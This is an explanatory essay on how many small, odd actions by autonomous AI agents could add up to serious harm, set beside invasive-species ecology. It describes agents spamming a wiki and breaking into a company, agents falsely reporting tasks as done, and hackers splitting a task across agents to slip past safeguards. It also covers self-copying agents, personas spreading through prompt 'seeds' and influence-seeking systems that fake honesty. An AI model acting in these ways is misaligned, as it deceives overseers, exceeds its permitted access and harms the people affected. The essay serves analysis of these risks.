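# Gradual and unnoticed risks from autonomous AI systems

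## What is the claim, and how does it differ from the usual picture of an AI disaster?

Gradual risk from autonomous AI systems is the possibility that serious harm builds up from many small, odd and apparently harmless actions, rather than arriving in one disaster that everyone would recognise. In one example, on 2 June 2026 the volunteer moderator of DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, noticed what looked like spam. The moderator then spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, a total of tens of hours of work according to Business Today (2026). AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had created the pages. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to the largely dormant site in about two months and used it as a message board.

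### What agents do, and why they surprise people

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (the window where programmers type instructions to a computer). A chatbot stops after answering a message, while an agent with a goal can look things up, run programs, send messages, check the result and try again. According to a March 2026 commentary in Fortune, an agent could do whatever a person could do on a computer.

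Programmers took to agents first. Axios' *The bot population bomb* describes how the practice spread in early 2026, starting with a project that had dozens of coding agents work together. Then came OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines and that calls on larger AI models to carry out tasks, and Moltbook, a discussion forum for agents only. Axios called the boom a "massive uncontrolled experiment". Much of the use is mundane. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an agent running a shop inside its office (Anthropic, 2026). Gizmodo reported that the chief technology officer of a financial firm had an agent fill gaps in Wikipedia, and that Wikipedia banned it. Furze's *Rogue AI* lists a case in Australia in which someone's AI assistant bumped a stranger off a gym waitlist, alongside break-ins at computer companies.

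The gym case belongs with the break-ins because both arose in a similar way, with people stating the goal and leaving the means open. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found this pattern across dozens of AI breaches. Humans set the objective, the agents improvised, and when something blocked one route, they kept looking for another. Someone who asks an assistant to get them a place in a class has limits in mind on how it should do so, but rarely writes them down.

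A model that behaved well in its developer's tests may still surprise people when it runs in conditions nobody tested. The post *AIs will be used in "unhinged" configurations* argues that models end up in strange set-ups because of common prompting habits, bugs, and choices in scaffolding (the ordinary software that surrounds a model and feeds it instructions). Some failures may also serve no goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of advanced models into bias, which recurs in the same direction, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The distinction matters for a theory in which harm builds up gradually, because errors in the same direction add up while scattered ones partly cancel.

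Odd behaviour is anything an agent does that nobody asked for or expected, whether or not it does harm. This deliberately broad definition includes the gym waitlist and the wiki pages, as well as a clever shortcut that pleases the owner.

### The four premises

The claim that odd behaviour could add up to serious harm rests on four premises:

1. Agents do many odd things, most of them harmless taken singly.
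2. Some of these behaviours persist, spread or combine.
3. People who see them usually find an innocent explanation or leave the matter to others.
4. By the time the total is recognisable, it is costly or impossible to reverse.

The argument needs all four premises. If odd behaviours never persist or combine, they remain small nuisances, however many there are. If people look into oddities early, they stop the build-up while it is still small. And if people can easily undo the accumulated effects, recognising them late means some cleaning up and little else. The premises concern different things (software, networks of software, human judgement, and how easily institutions can change course), so good evidence for one gives little support to the others.

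The easiest part of the claim to support is that agents do many odd things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, includes more than 100 task solutions that METR judged to be cheating. It also includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. But 21 of those 24 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects which companies publish incidents more than whose agents misbehave. A catalogue of misconduct will also miss most oddities that bothered no one. The claim that each odd act is harmless on its own has exceptions too. For example, Anthropic describes an OpenClaw agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

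There is evidence that persistence and spread can happen, but little on how often they do. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands on a computer, sometimes cooperating with them and sometimes trying to break them. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, so anyone relying on such reports would have a false record of what had happened. Outside the laboratory, volunteers following up the wiki case found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), though most of the finds were a handful of posts and much of what they found lacked independent confirmation.

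The premise about human judgement concerns ambiguous signs, which are observations that fit both a harmless explanation and a worrying one. Spam on a neglected wiki is a good example, because nearly all of it is just spam. The chatter on Moltbook is another. Some agents there alarmed people by appearing to plan human extinction, while programming experts called much of the talk impressive-looking and meaningless, as RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) recounts. The agent that Wikipedia banned later complained on Moltbook about its treatment, and readers could not tell whether it had done so unprompted or at its owner's suggestion.

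More information does not always settle how serious an incident is. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, notes that Reuters reviewed the findings of six researchers and groups and still described the agents' behaviour as in some ways "closer to spam" than to hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, calls the break-in the clearest warning shot so far, and also discusses an article denying that the models went rogue. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, thinks the more excited commentators were primed by old stories about AI escaping its makers. So people can miss a gradual risk without being careless or foolish, because the innocent explanation is usually correct.

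Irreversibility is the weakest of the four, at least for odd behaviour. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns that gradual problems may be deeply embedded in how society works by the time people notice them, and that a society dependent on AI would find it extremely hard to change course. That worry is reasonable for dependence on AI that works, but it is much less clear that it applies to odd behaviour, which few people would depend on. The wiki case suggests that odd behaviour can be reversed, since the edits stopped on 22 June and the clean-up took about five more weeks.

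### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Decisive risk is the risk of catastrophe from one sudden, overwhelming event, while accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that build up and interact. The distinction applies equally well to lesser disasters.

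The decisive version is the familiar one. In its best-known thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system whose sole goal is to make paperclips eliminates humanity, partly so that nobody can switch it off and partly for the raw material. Films show a cruder version, and the March commentary in Fortune warns of a "Terminator-style scenario". In these stories, people easily recognise that something has gone wrong but struggle to stop the machine.

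The difference is partly one of definition. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". By that definition, a slow build-up cannot count as a catastrophe, however badly it ends, and an analyst who adopts the definition will tend not to look for slow build-ups.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The collapse may be quick, so someone who saw only the final week might be unable to tell an accumulative catastrophe from a decisive one. The difference is that in an accumulative catastrophe, most of the damage happens in the preceding years, and the trigger could be an event that a healthier society would have withstood.

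The claim about agents borrows this structure but starts with oddities that are not obviously harms, such as a nonsense page on a wiki. Kasirzadeh's smaller disruptions are social harms such as misinformation, manipulation and mass surveillance, which people already argue about as harms. This difference makes the claim about agents harder to establish, since someone has to show how oddities turn into damage. It would also make any build-up harder to spot.

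Harm from many AI agents need not build up slowly. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns about millions or billions of agents, each working as intended, whose actions combine in ways nobody could predict. It compares this to a "flash crash", a market collapse that can be over in minutes. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who reviewed some of the wiki messages, told the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the greatest threat may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" instead of one superintelligent system. Both views replace the lone superintelligence with many agents, but neither implies a gradual build-up, because a swarm can do its damage within hours.

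### Slow, unnoticed, and noticed but left alone

Writers on gradual risk often do not distinguish between slow harm, unnoticed harm, and harm that people notice but do not act on, though each can occur without the others.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) illustrates slow harm with an imagined person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and keeps endorsing the same story, and alternatives become harder to consider. The paper does not claim that this happens in every system. Such harm is hard to establish because there is no single bad answer to inspect, and an isolated person may be using the assistant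 because they were already isolated. The harm need not be hidden, however, since a friend might see the whole thing happening.

The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of unnoticed harm, though a break-in is hardly gradual. Seetharaman and Satter report that it went undetected for more than a week. Nobody had seen it during that time, so people had not grown used to it or explained it away.

If the reporting is right, OpenAI noticed the wiki activity but did not act on it. Seetharaman and Satter write that company officials learned of the activity weeks before it became public and kept quiet about it while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Four people told them that attempts to widen the internal investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. By the sources' account, the company already had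 the information, so better detection would not have helped.

The moderator of the wiki fits none of these descriptions neatly. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. But the moderator had already noticed something and had been deleting pages since June. Nobody recognized until August that the pages formed a pattern and that AI agents had written them. Much of the argument about gradual risk depends on this difference between noticing an event and understanding it.

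### Where the argument comes from

No single founding text states all four premises about odd agent behaviour. The argument draws on several writers, most of whom were writing about slightly different subjects. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, urged readers to stop treating AI dangers as competing scenarios and to picture many side effects arriving at once. Kasirzadeh contributed the idea of accumulation, and Schneier on Security the idea that agents can jointly cause trouble while each works properly. Li and colleagues explain why slow harm escapes notice, but they write about how conversations with an assistant affect its users.

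*Into the mist* (Clark, 2026), a February essay by a co-founder of Anthropic, is probably the closest thing to an early statement about agents themselves. Clark calls Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world, and describes it as a giant scratchpad that all the agents can read and write. Clark asks how agents might use such a scratchpad to influence newcomers and to coordinate, and expects people to need AI translators to follow what is going on. The essay covers persistence, spread and some of the difficulty of understanding, though mostly as questions, and contains little about people explaining the signs away or about the result being hard to undo.

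One can also accept much of the gradual picture and reject the alarming conclusion. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed and expects many of them within a few years. Achiam calls loss of control "a matter of degree" and guesses that the outcome will be nowhere near as catastrophic as people now predict. He asks what coercive power such systems would have. The blog's answer is that they could take over the software behind payments, power grids and air traffic control. Much of the disagreement is over whether stray agents would ever get from neglected wikis to systems like those.

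## How could behaviours that are harmless one by one add up to serious harm?

Small AI failures could reach the systems that society depends on through agents' own actions, or because people put AI in charge of those systems for doing the work well. Most published arguments about gradual risk concern people handing over decisions, so they offer less support than they first appear to for the claim that agents' odd behaviour could add up to serious harm.

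### Handing over decisions

The earliest of these arguments is *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. It tells two stories, and the one about handing over decisions starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error works well when someone can quickly measure success, and machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale. A campaign can test thousands of messages to see which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use a test like that to work out whether he should. So as AI improves, society's ability to achieve what it can measure grows faster than its ability to get what it wants.

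Doing well on the measures then no longer means achieving the goals. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints end up suppressing them, and companies that aim for profit end up manipulating their customers. For a while people notice and fix the measures. Eventually, Christiano argues, fixing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people leave that to trial and error as well. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

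The step about repair is the most open to doubt, because institutions have often replaced bad measures in the past. Christiano explains why repair would get harder but doesn't estimate when it would become too hard.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the fullest argument about handing over decisions. It has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and states mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
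2. They do so partly because people vote, buy and strike, and partly because they cannot function without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
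6. If people lose influence in all of them together, they may end up unable to command resources or even to meet basic needs.

This argument does not require any AI system to seek power or malfunction. Firms that insist on slow human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and the economy may look healthy while this happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford necessities. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems and no single defining event.

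This argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. Norway, a democracy before it found oil, is an obvious exception. If laws and elections can hold institutions to their purpose without economic dependence, the argument is much weaker. The argument would apply even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked, so it has little to do with odd behaviour.

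### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected system affect one another. In this analysis, a disaster develops in four steps. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as a bug in one AI model. It then spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Next, its effects grow, either because those systems build on the faulty output or because the effects loop back to where they began. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as glass shatters under rising pressure. Unlike in a run of bad luck, each disturbance leaves society less able to correct the next one.

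Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

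The scenario makes the hypothesis easier to picture, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is likely. It is also a strange example of small harms, since anyone living with mass unemployment would know something was wrong. The trigger is an orchestrated attack, which someone presumably ordered.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, splits a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to test: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales starts by setting aside the usual threats, assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no agent has unlimited ambitions.

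The claim about interaction carries most of the weight. Bales defends it by arguing that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with any harm:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments.
- Emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in Britain, where at peak times the health system had little capacity to spare.
- Rich people can shield themselves from the consequences, so they have less reason to act.
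- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is happening.

A society in that state could let a few people or countries take nearly all power, or drift into letting AI make its central decisions. It could also fall to an AI takeover that a healthier society would have stopped.

Bales concedes that interactions can reduce harm too. For example, dramatic accidents might encourage careful regulation of AI, which could also limit the other kinds of harm. Bales sets such cases aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for a threat model, but it does not establish whether harmful interactions would outweigh helpful ones.

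Autonomous behaviour plays a small part in both accounts, where most of the harms come from people misusing AI or from economies reorganising around it. Bales also counts accidents, including cases where an AI system competently pursues a goal that nobody wanted, and odd agent behaviour would fall into this category.

Li and colleagues write mainly about people talking to assistants, which is even further from autonomous agents, but they draw on research into repeated exposure. They report that social media users whose moral outrage won approval were more likely to express outrage later. A safety test would miss this kind of effect if it checked an assistant's replies one at a time, a mistake they call trajectory neglect.

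The evidence about assistants themselves is mixed. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that three weeks with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found human company. A four-week trial found no significant effect from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the chatbot may not have been the cause.

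### Agents that seem useful

The other story in *What failure looks like* is about autonomous systems that come to seek influence. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of the behaviours it tries may be ways of seeking influence, and these would score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They are hard to weed out, because rewarding systems for seeming honest also rewards those that are merely good at seeming honest.

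AI systems that seek influence would at first gain it by being useful, such as by making money for their owners or giving advice that people want to follow. Now and then one would fail badly. Eventually society would depend on so many of them that it could not recover if they all failed together, and a war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking. One reason for hope is that training changes systems gradually, so they may acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to profit from seeking influence.

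This story fits the theory about odd behaviour less well than it seems to. A system that gains influence by being useful has strong reason to avoid acting oddly. A catalogue of every strange act by every agent might therefore contain many clumsy systems but none of the ones that worried Christiano.

### Five ways for small things to build up

Some of the mechanisms behind these arguments apply to odd behaviour even where the argument as a whole does not.

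The simplest way is addition. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Emissions add up because they enter the same atmosphere and stay there. Odd acts by agents rarely have a common unit in which to add them up. One exception is the time people spend cleaning up, as the moderator of the German wiki found.

The effects of an agent's actions can add up over months only if the actions leave something behind, such as a file, an account or a program that an agent uses later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write and keep their own tools. One agent wrote a tool for finding personal details in customer data, with a fixed list of things to look for, such as names and phone numbers. The tool suited that job, but the agent later used it on medical data and left in ages and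 postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, the agents handled the later task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Some failures came from a flaw in the stored tool, and others from careless use of a sound one. The researchers designed each pair around a known type of security flaw, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower.

Changes that agents leave behind can also interact. Suppose that one agent leaves an unused account open on a company's server, and another, on an unrelated job, switches off a log that was filling the disk. Each change is only a bit untidy by itself, but together they give an intruder an unmonitored way in.

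In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes hackers who got a spying campaign past Anthropic's safeguards by splitting it into innocent-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude agents. Anderson concludes that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe. But the hackers designed that combination deliberately, and it is much less clear how often harmful combinations would arise by accident.

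Correlated failure can cause sudden harm after exposure to it has built up slowly. Many agents are copies of the same few models, so whatever confuses one copy may confuse the rest. Suppose a million copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at a task. If they fail independently, the number of failures will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they all react to the same cue, usually none will fail, but about once in 10,000 occasions all million will. The average is 100 failures in both cases, so someone who looks only at the average failure rate cannot tell a safe arrangement from a very dangerous one.

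Anderson sees two ways this could happen. Agents may pass a bad idea to one another, or they may all meet the same trigger in a shared place, such as a company's code base or a popular website. For this reason, Anderson wants the AI systems that monitor agents to run on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. The risk may be modest for now, since one study Anderson cites found that the spread of bad ideas between agents was easy to mitigate.

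The last mechanism is gradual change in an agent that learns from its own work, which Shao and colleagues call misevolution when the result is harmful. They had a coding agent work through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and write itself notes on which strategies worked. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this but only 54.4% when it had the notes, although nobody had attacked it or altered the underlying model.

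In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent went through 100 rounds of conversation. Its safety scores held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. By contrast, models that trained on data they had generated themselves got worse gradually. So an agent that learns from experience can drift gradually or change abruptly after one mistake is rewarded.

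The remedies Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. When they told the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better or worse. Ordinary work was enough to cause the change, which is the more durable finding.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Whether leftovers pile up depends on how fast they arrive and disappear. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one million agents each do 100 tasks a day and that one task in 10,000 goes oddly. That gives 10,000 odd acts a day. If 1% of these leave something lasting, 100 new items appear daily. Suppose also that 2% of the existing items disappear each day because they expire or someone deletes them.

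The number of traces stops growing when as many disappear each day as arrive. With 100 arriving each day and 2% of the total disappearing, it settles at 5,000. Starting from zero, it gets halfway there in about five weeks and 95% of the way in about five months. Over a year the agents commit 3.65 million odd acts, but on these assumptions only about 5,000 traces remain at the end.

If removal slows to 1% of the stock a day while agents still add 100 items a day, the stock settles at 10,000 instead. A fixed limit on removals is worse. If a team can clear only 80 items a day, the stock grows by 20 a day and never settles. The same team could keep up with a fifth fewer agents, because they would add only 80 items a day.

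Now suppose items can interact in pairs. A stock of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million pairs, and a stock of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Halving the removal rate doubles the stock, so it roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could combine badly. If pairs also produce new items, as when an agent finds two old programs and builds a third from them, the stock may never level off. The last column of the table assumes that every million pairs adds one new item a day.

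| Share of items removed each day | Stock without interaction | Pairs in that stock | Stock if pairs produce new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 12.5 million | about 5,900 |
| 1.5% | about 6,700 | 22 million | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 million | never settles |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 200 million | never settles |

The stock cannot settle if the removal rate is below about 1.4% a day. In general, if *a* items arrive each day, a share *r* of the stock disappears each day, and each pair produces *c* new items a day, the stock can settle only if *r*² is at least 2*ac*. Leftovers that copied themselves could also grow without limit, even without pairing.

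The timing of the growth matters as much as the threshold. If removal dropped from 2% to 1%, the stock would climb from 5,900 to 10,000 in about 11 weeks, reach 20,000 about eight months after the drop, and pass 100,000 only four or five months after that. For most of the first year, the people in charge could reasonably call the increase modest.

A shock could have the same effect even if the removal rate stayed at 2%. A sudden influx that pushed the stock past about 34,000 would set off runaway growth, because pairs would then produce new items faster than items were removed. This is a small version of Kasirzadeh's triggering event, although here the danger depends entirely on the assumption that pairs produce new items.

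### The objection from ordinary correction

The main objection is that most harmless acts do not add up to any harm. Five thousand stray files scattered across the internet are still only stray files, and the illustration gives their number but not the damage they do. Many problems are also corrected without anyone noticing them, as accounts expire, companies wipe old servers, and updates overwrite altered settings.

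In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to learn from mistakes. They also think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. Where market pressure is not enough, regulators can step in. The Flash Crash of 2010, for example, led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Engineers can also restrict what an AI system can access, make its actions reversible and audit it regularly.

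Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They consider accumulative risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Cars are a favourable case for correction, though, because when a car hits someone, it is usually clear which car did it and who made it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, where they acknowledge that correction has worked badly. Researchers still disagree about which harms social media feeds cause, market pressure did not make companies fix them, and regulators were slow.

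Stray agents seem more like social media in this respect. The wiki moderator could delete pages without knowing who had written them, but could not get the source turned off. The essay was also written before the agent boom of early 2026, so its account of slow adoption is based on an earlier period.

Jedlička (2026) raises a sociological version of the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, allows only for feedback that makes matters worse, and so describes societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, real people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it, and some of those fights would change the outcome.

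That complaint is fair about the scenarios but goes too far when applied to the arguments. Kasirzadeh's diagram of a build-up includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and argue that influence between institutions can run in the wrong direction, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

Jedlička also stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events more than to the events themselves. This is reassuring about mass unemployment, which people will certainly form opinions about, but much less so about odd behaviour that looks like spam, which they will treat as spam even if it contributes to serious harm.

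Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Such a failure could serve as a warning shot, a visible but limited incident that prompts action before a worse one. Small failures are still worth stopping, but a record with few incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### When accumulation outruns correction

Ordinary correction is the sensible default, and anyone who predicts a dangerous build-up should explain why it would fail. The arguments so far suggest several conditions under which it could:

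- Leftovers arrive faster than people can remove them. This is likeliest where the number of agents grows quickly and the clean-up depends on volunteers or a fixed staff.
- Leftovers combine, so that the harm grows faster than their number.
- The harm damages the means of repair. An agent's false report that a job is finished is one example.
- The corrector shares the fault. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss what they miss, and a regulator who relies on a bad measure will approve whatever scores well on it.
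- Nobody can trace the harm to its source, so whoever could stop it has little reason to.

Some of these conditions are more serious than others. A shortage of moderators alone creates a growing nuisance that more staff or better software could fix. There is much more reason to worry when leftovers combine inside systems that people cannot easily switch off, and when the software for finding them runs on the same models that produced them.

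## How far does the comparison with slow biological spread hold?

Ecologists know of many cases in which a few plants or animals arrived somewhere new, went almost unnoticed for years and then proved impossible to remove. Some people compare stray AI agents to these species, as in the TechRadar headline *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. The comparison explains well why people notice growth late. It explains less well how odd AI behaviour has spread so far, because people have done most of the spreading.

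### How an invasion unfolds

An invasion starts with an introduction, when people bring a species, deliberately or by accident, to a place it could not have reached on its own. A lag phase often follows, in which the species is present but rare. Its numbers then grow rapidly until it runs short of space or food and growth levels off, which ecologists call saturation.

The lag can outlast the people who made the introduction. Brazilian pepper, an ornamental tree, arrived in Florida in the nineteenth century but did not become conspicuous in the wild until around the 1960s. Such lags have several causes:

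- Steady doubling is hard to see while numbers are small.
- Scattered individuals may fail to find mates or pollinators.
- The species may need to adapt, or to wait for a change in its surroundings such as a new road or a run of warm winters.
- Seeds can lie in the soil for years before they sprout.
- Nobody may be looking, in which case the lag is partly a gap in the records.

A lag caused by steady doubling ends on a fairly predictable date, but one that ends only when the surroundings change may end next year or never.

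Because of lags, some damage is still to come even if no new species arrives. Ecologists call this invasion debt. In South Africa, according to *Detection, assessment and eradication of invasive species*, invasive plants cost an estimated 6.5 billion rand a year, and their impact on the benefits people get from nature is likely to rise about tenfold if nobody manages them.

Most introduced species never become pests, though. Under a rough and much-disputed rule of thumb, about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those settles permanently, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. The famous invasions are the ones that succeeded, so anyone who judges a new arrival by them will overestimate the danger.

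### Why late removal costs so much

The best figures on removal come from a study by Rejmánek and Pitcairn in Veitch and Clout's *Turning the tide* (2002), a collection of papers on eradicating invasive species. They examined 53 infestations of 18 weeds that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated once its staff had found none of the weed there for three years in a row.

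| Area infested at the start (hectares) | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work hours if eradicated | Average work hours if still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 15 | 13 (87%) | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 14 | 5 (36%) | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 13 | 3 (23%) | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 4 | 0 | – | 42,751 |

At the study's rate of $96 an hour, clearing one of the smallest infestations cost about $6,000. The department had spent about $4 million on each of the largest without finishing. In every size class, the unfinished projects had taken more hours on average than the successful ones, so greater effort does not explain the successes.

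The groups are small, and some of the unfinished projects may have succeeded later. Also, in all three successes above 100 hectares, the plants that needed treatment were scattered and covered less than one hectare in total. Staff had to keep searching the whole area for survivors, so how thinly the plants had spread mattered as well as how many there were.

Eradication also depends on how easily people can see the plant. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* suggests that people may be able to eradicate infestations of more than 1,000 hectares if the weed is easy to spot, matures slowly and has short-lived seeds. For some weeds of natural ecosystems, the practical limit may be ten times lower.

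In 1999 the Caribbean black-striped mussel was discovered in Cullen Bay, a 12.5-hectare site in Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of arriving. Authorities quarantined the bay and treated it with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel had not reappeared nearly a decade later. By contrast, witchweed, a parasitic plant, had spread across 20,000 square kilometres of North and South Carolina. Rejmánek and Pitcairn report that 45 years of work, costing more than $250 million, reduced it to 28 square kilometres of very light growth.

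California has repeatedly declared the oriental fruit fly eliminated, but *The failure of success* found that the flies kept returning to the same areas at shorter and shorter intervals. According to the study, the official criteria for declaring elimination were too easy to meet. A period without sightings is weak evidence that something is gone if it is hard to spot when rare.

### The arithmetic of noticing late

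The simplest description of growth with a limit is the logistic equation:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of individuals, *K* is the largest number the surroundings can support, and *r* is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. While *N* is far below *K*, the part in brackets is close to 1 and the population grows by a steady percentage. As *N* approaches *K*, it shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

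Suppose ten individuals arrive and their number doubles every month while there is room (so *r* is about 0.69 a month), up to a limit of one million. Suppose also that someone first notices a problem when the population reaches 10,000, the detection threshold.

| Month | Number present | Removals a month needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 320 | 220 |
| 10 | 10,100 | 7,000 |
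| 15 | 247,000 | 129,000 |
| 20 | 913,000 | 55,000 |

Observers first detect the population after about ten months, when it is only 1% of its eventual size. Growing from 10 individuals to a million would take roughly seventeen doublings, and about ten of them have already happened by then. The population reaches half its eventual size less than seven months later. The growth seems sudden only because nobody saw the earlier doublings, not because the individuals changed in month ten.

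A team that could remove 1,000 a month would easily eliminate the population in month five but would be too far behind to catch up in month ten. Halving the detection threshold gives the team only one extra month. Noticing the population at 100 instead of 10,000 gives it six or seven extra months and leaves a hundredth as many to remove.

The equation assumes that individuals produce more individuals, as rabbits do. A stray file on a server usually doesn't copy itself, so the example applies to AI only if something in the AI case reproduces.

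### What could spread among AI systems

One thing that could spread is the set of text files that defines an agent. An OpenClaw agent's name, personality, standing instructions and everything else that makes it distinct from any other can fit in about 50 kilobytes of text. The underlying AI model is separate, usually runs on a company's servers and can be millions of times larger. An agent that got a copy of its files running on another machine would have reproduced without anyone stealing the model, so company safeguards against model theft would do little to prevent it.

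The evidence that AI systems can copy themselves comes mainly from experiments. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one in which systems replicated without explicit prompting and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Copying alone would not sustain a population, because each copy also needs somewhere to run and a way to pay for it. If such agents did spread, the most likely early harms would be scams, spam and stolen computing power, as with computer viruses.

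Another candidate is a persona, a recognisable character that a chatbot adopts and people then pass on. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described a wave of these from April 2025. Lopez called them spiral personas because of their marked interest in spirals. Users came to believe that an AI had awakened and often formed a close relationship with it. Many then published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

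*The Rise of Parasitic AI* traces almost all of these personas to some form of ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, which many users were fond of. Users fairly commonly carried the personas over to other models, often at the AI's suggestion. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the persona started a project with its user in about 30% of cases.

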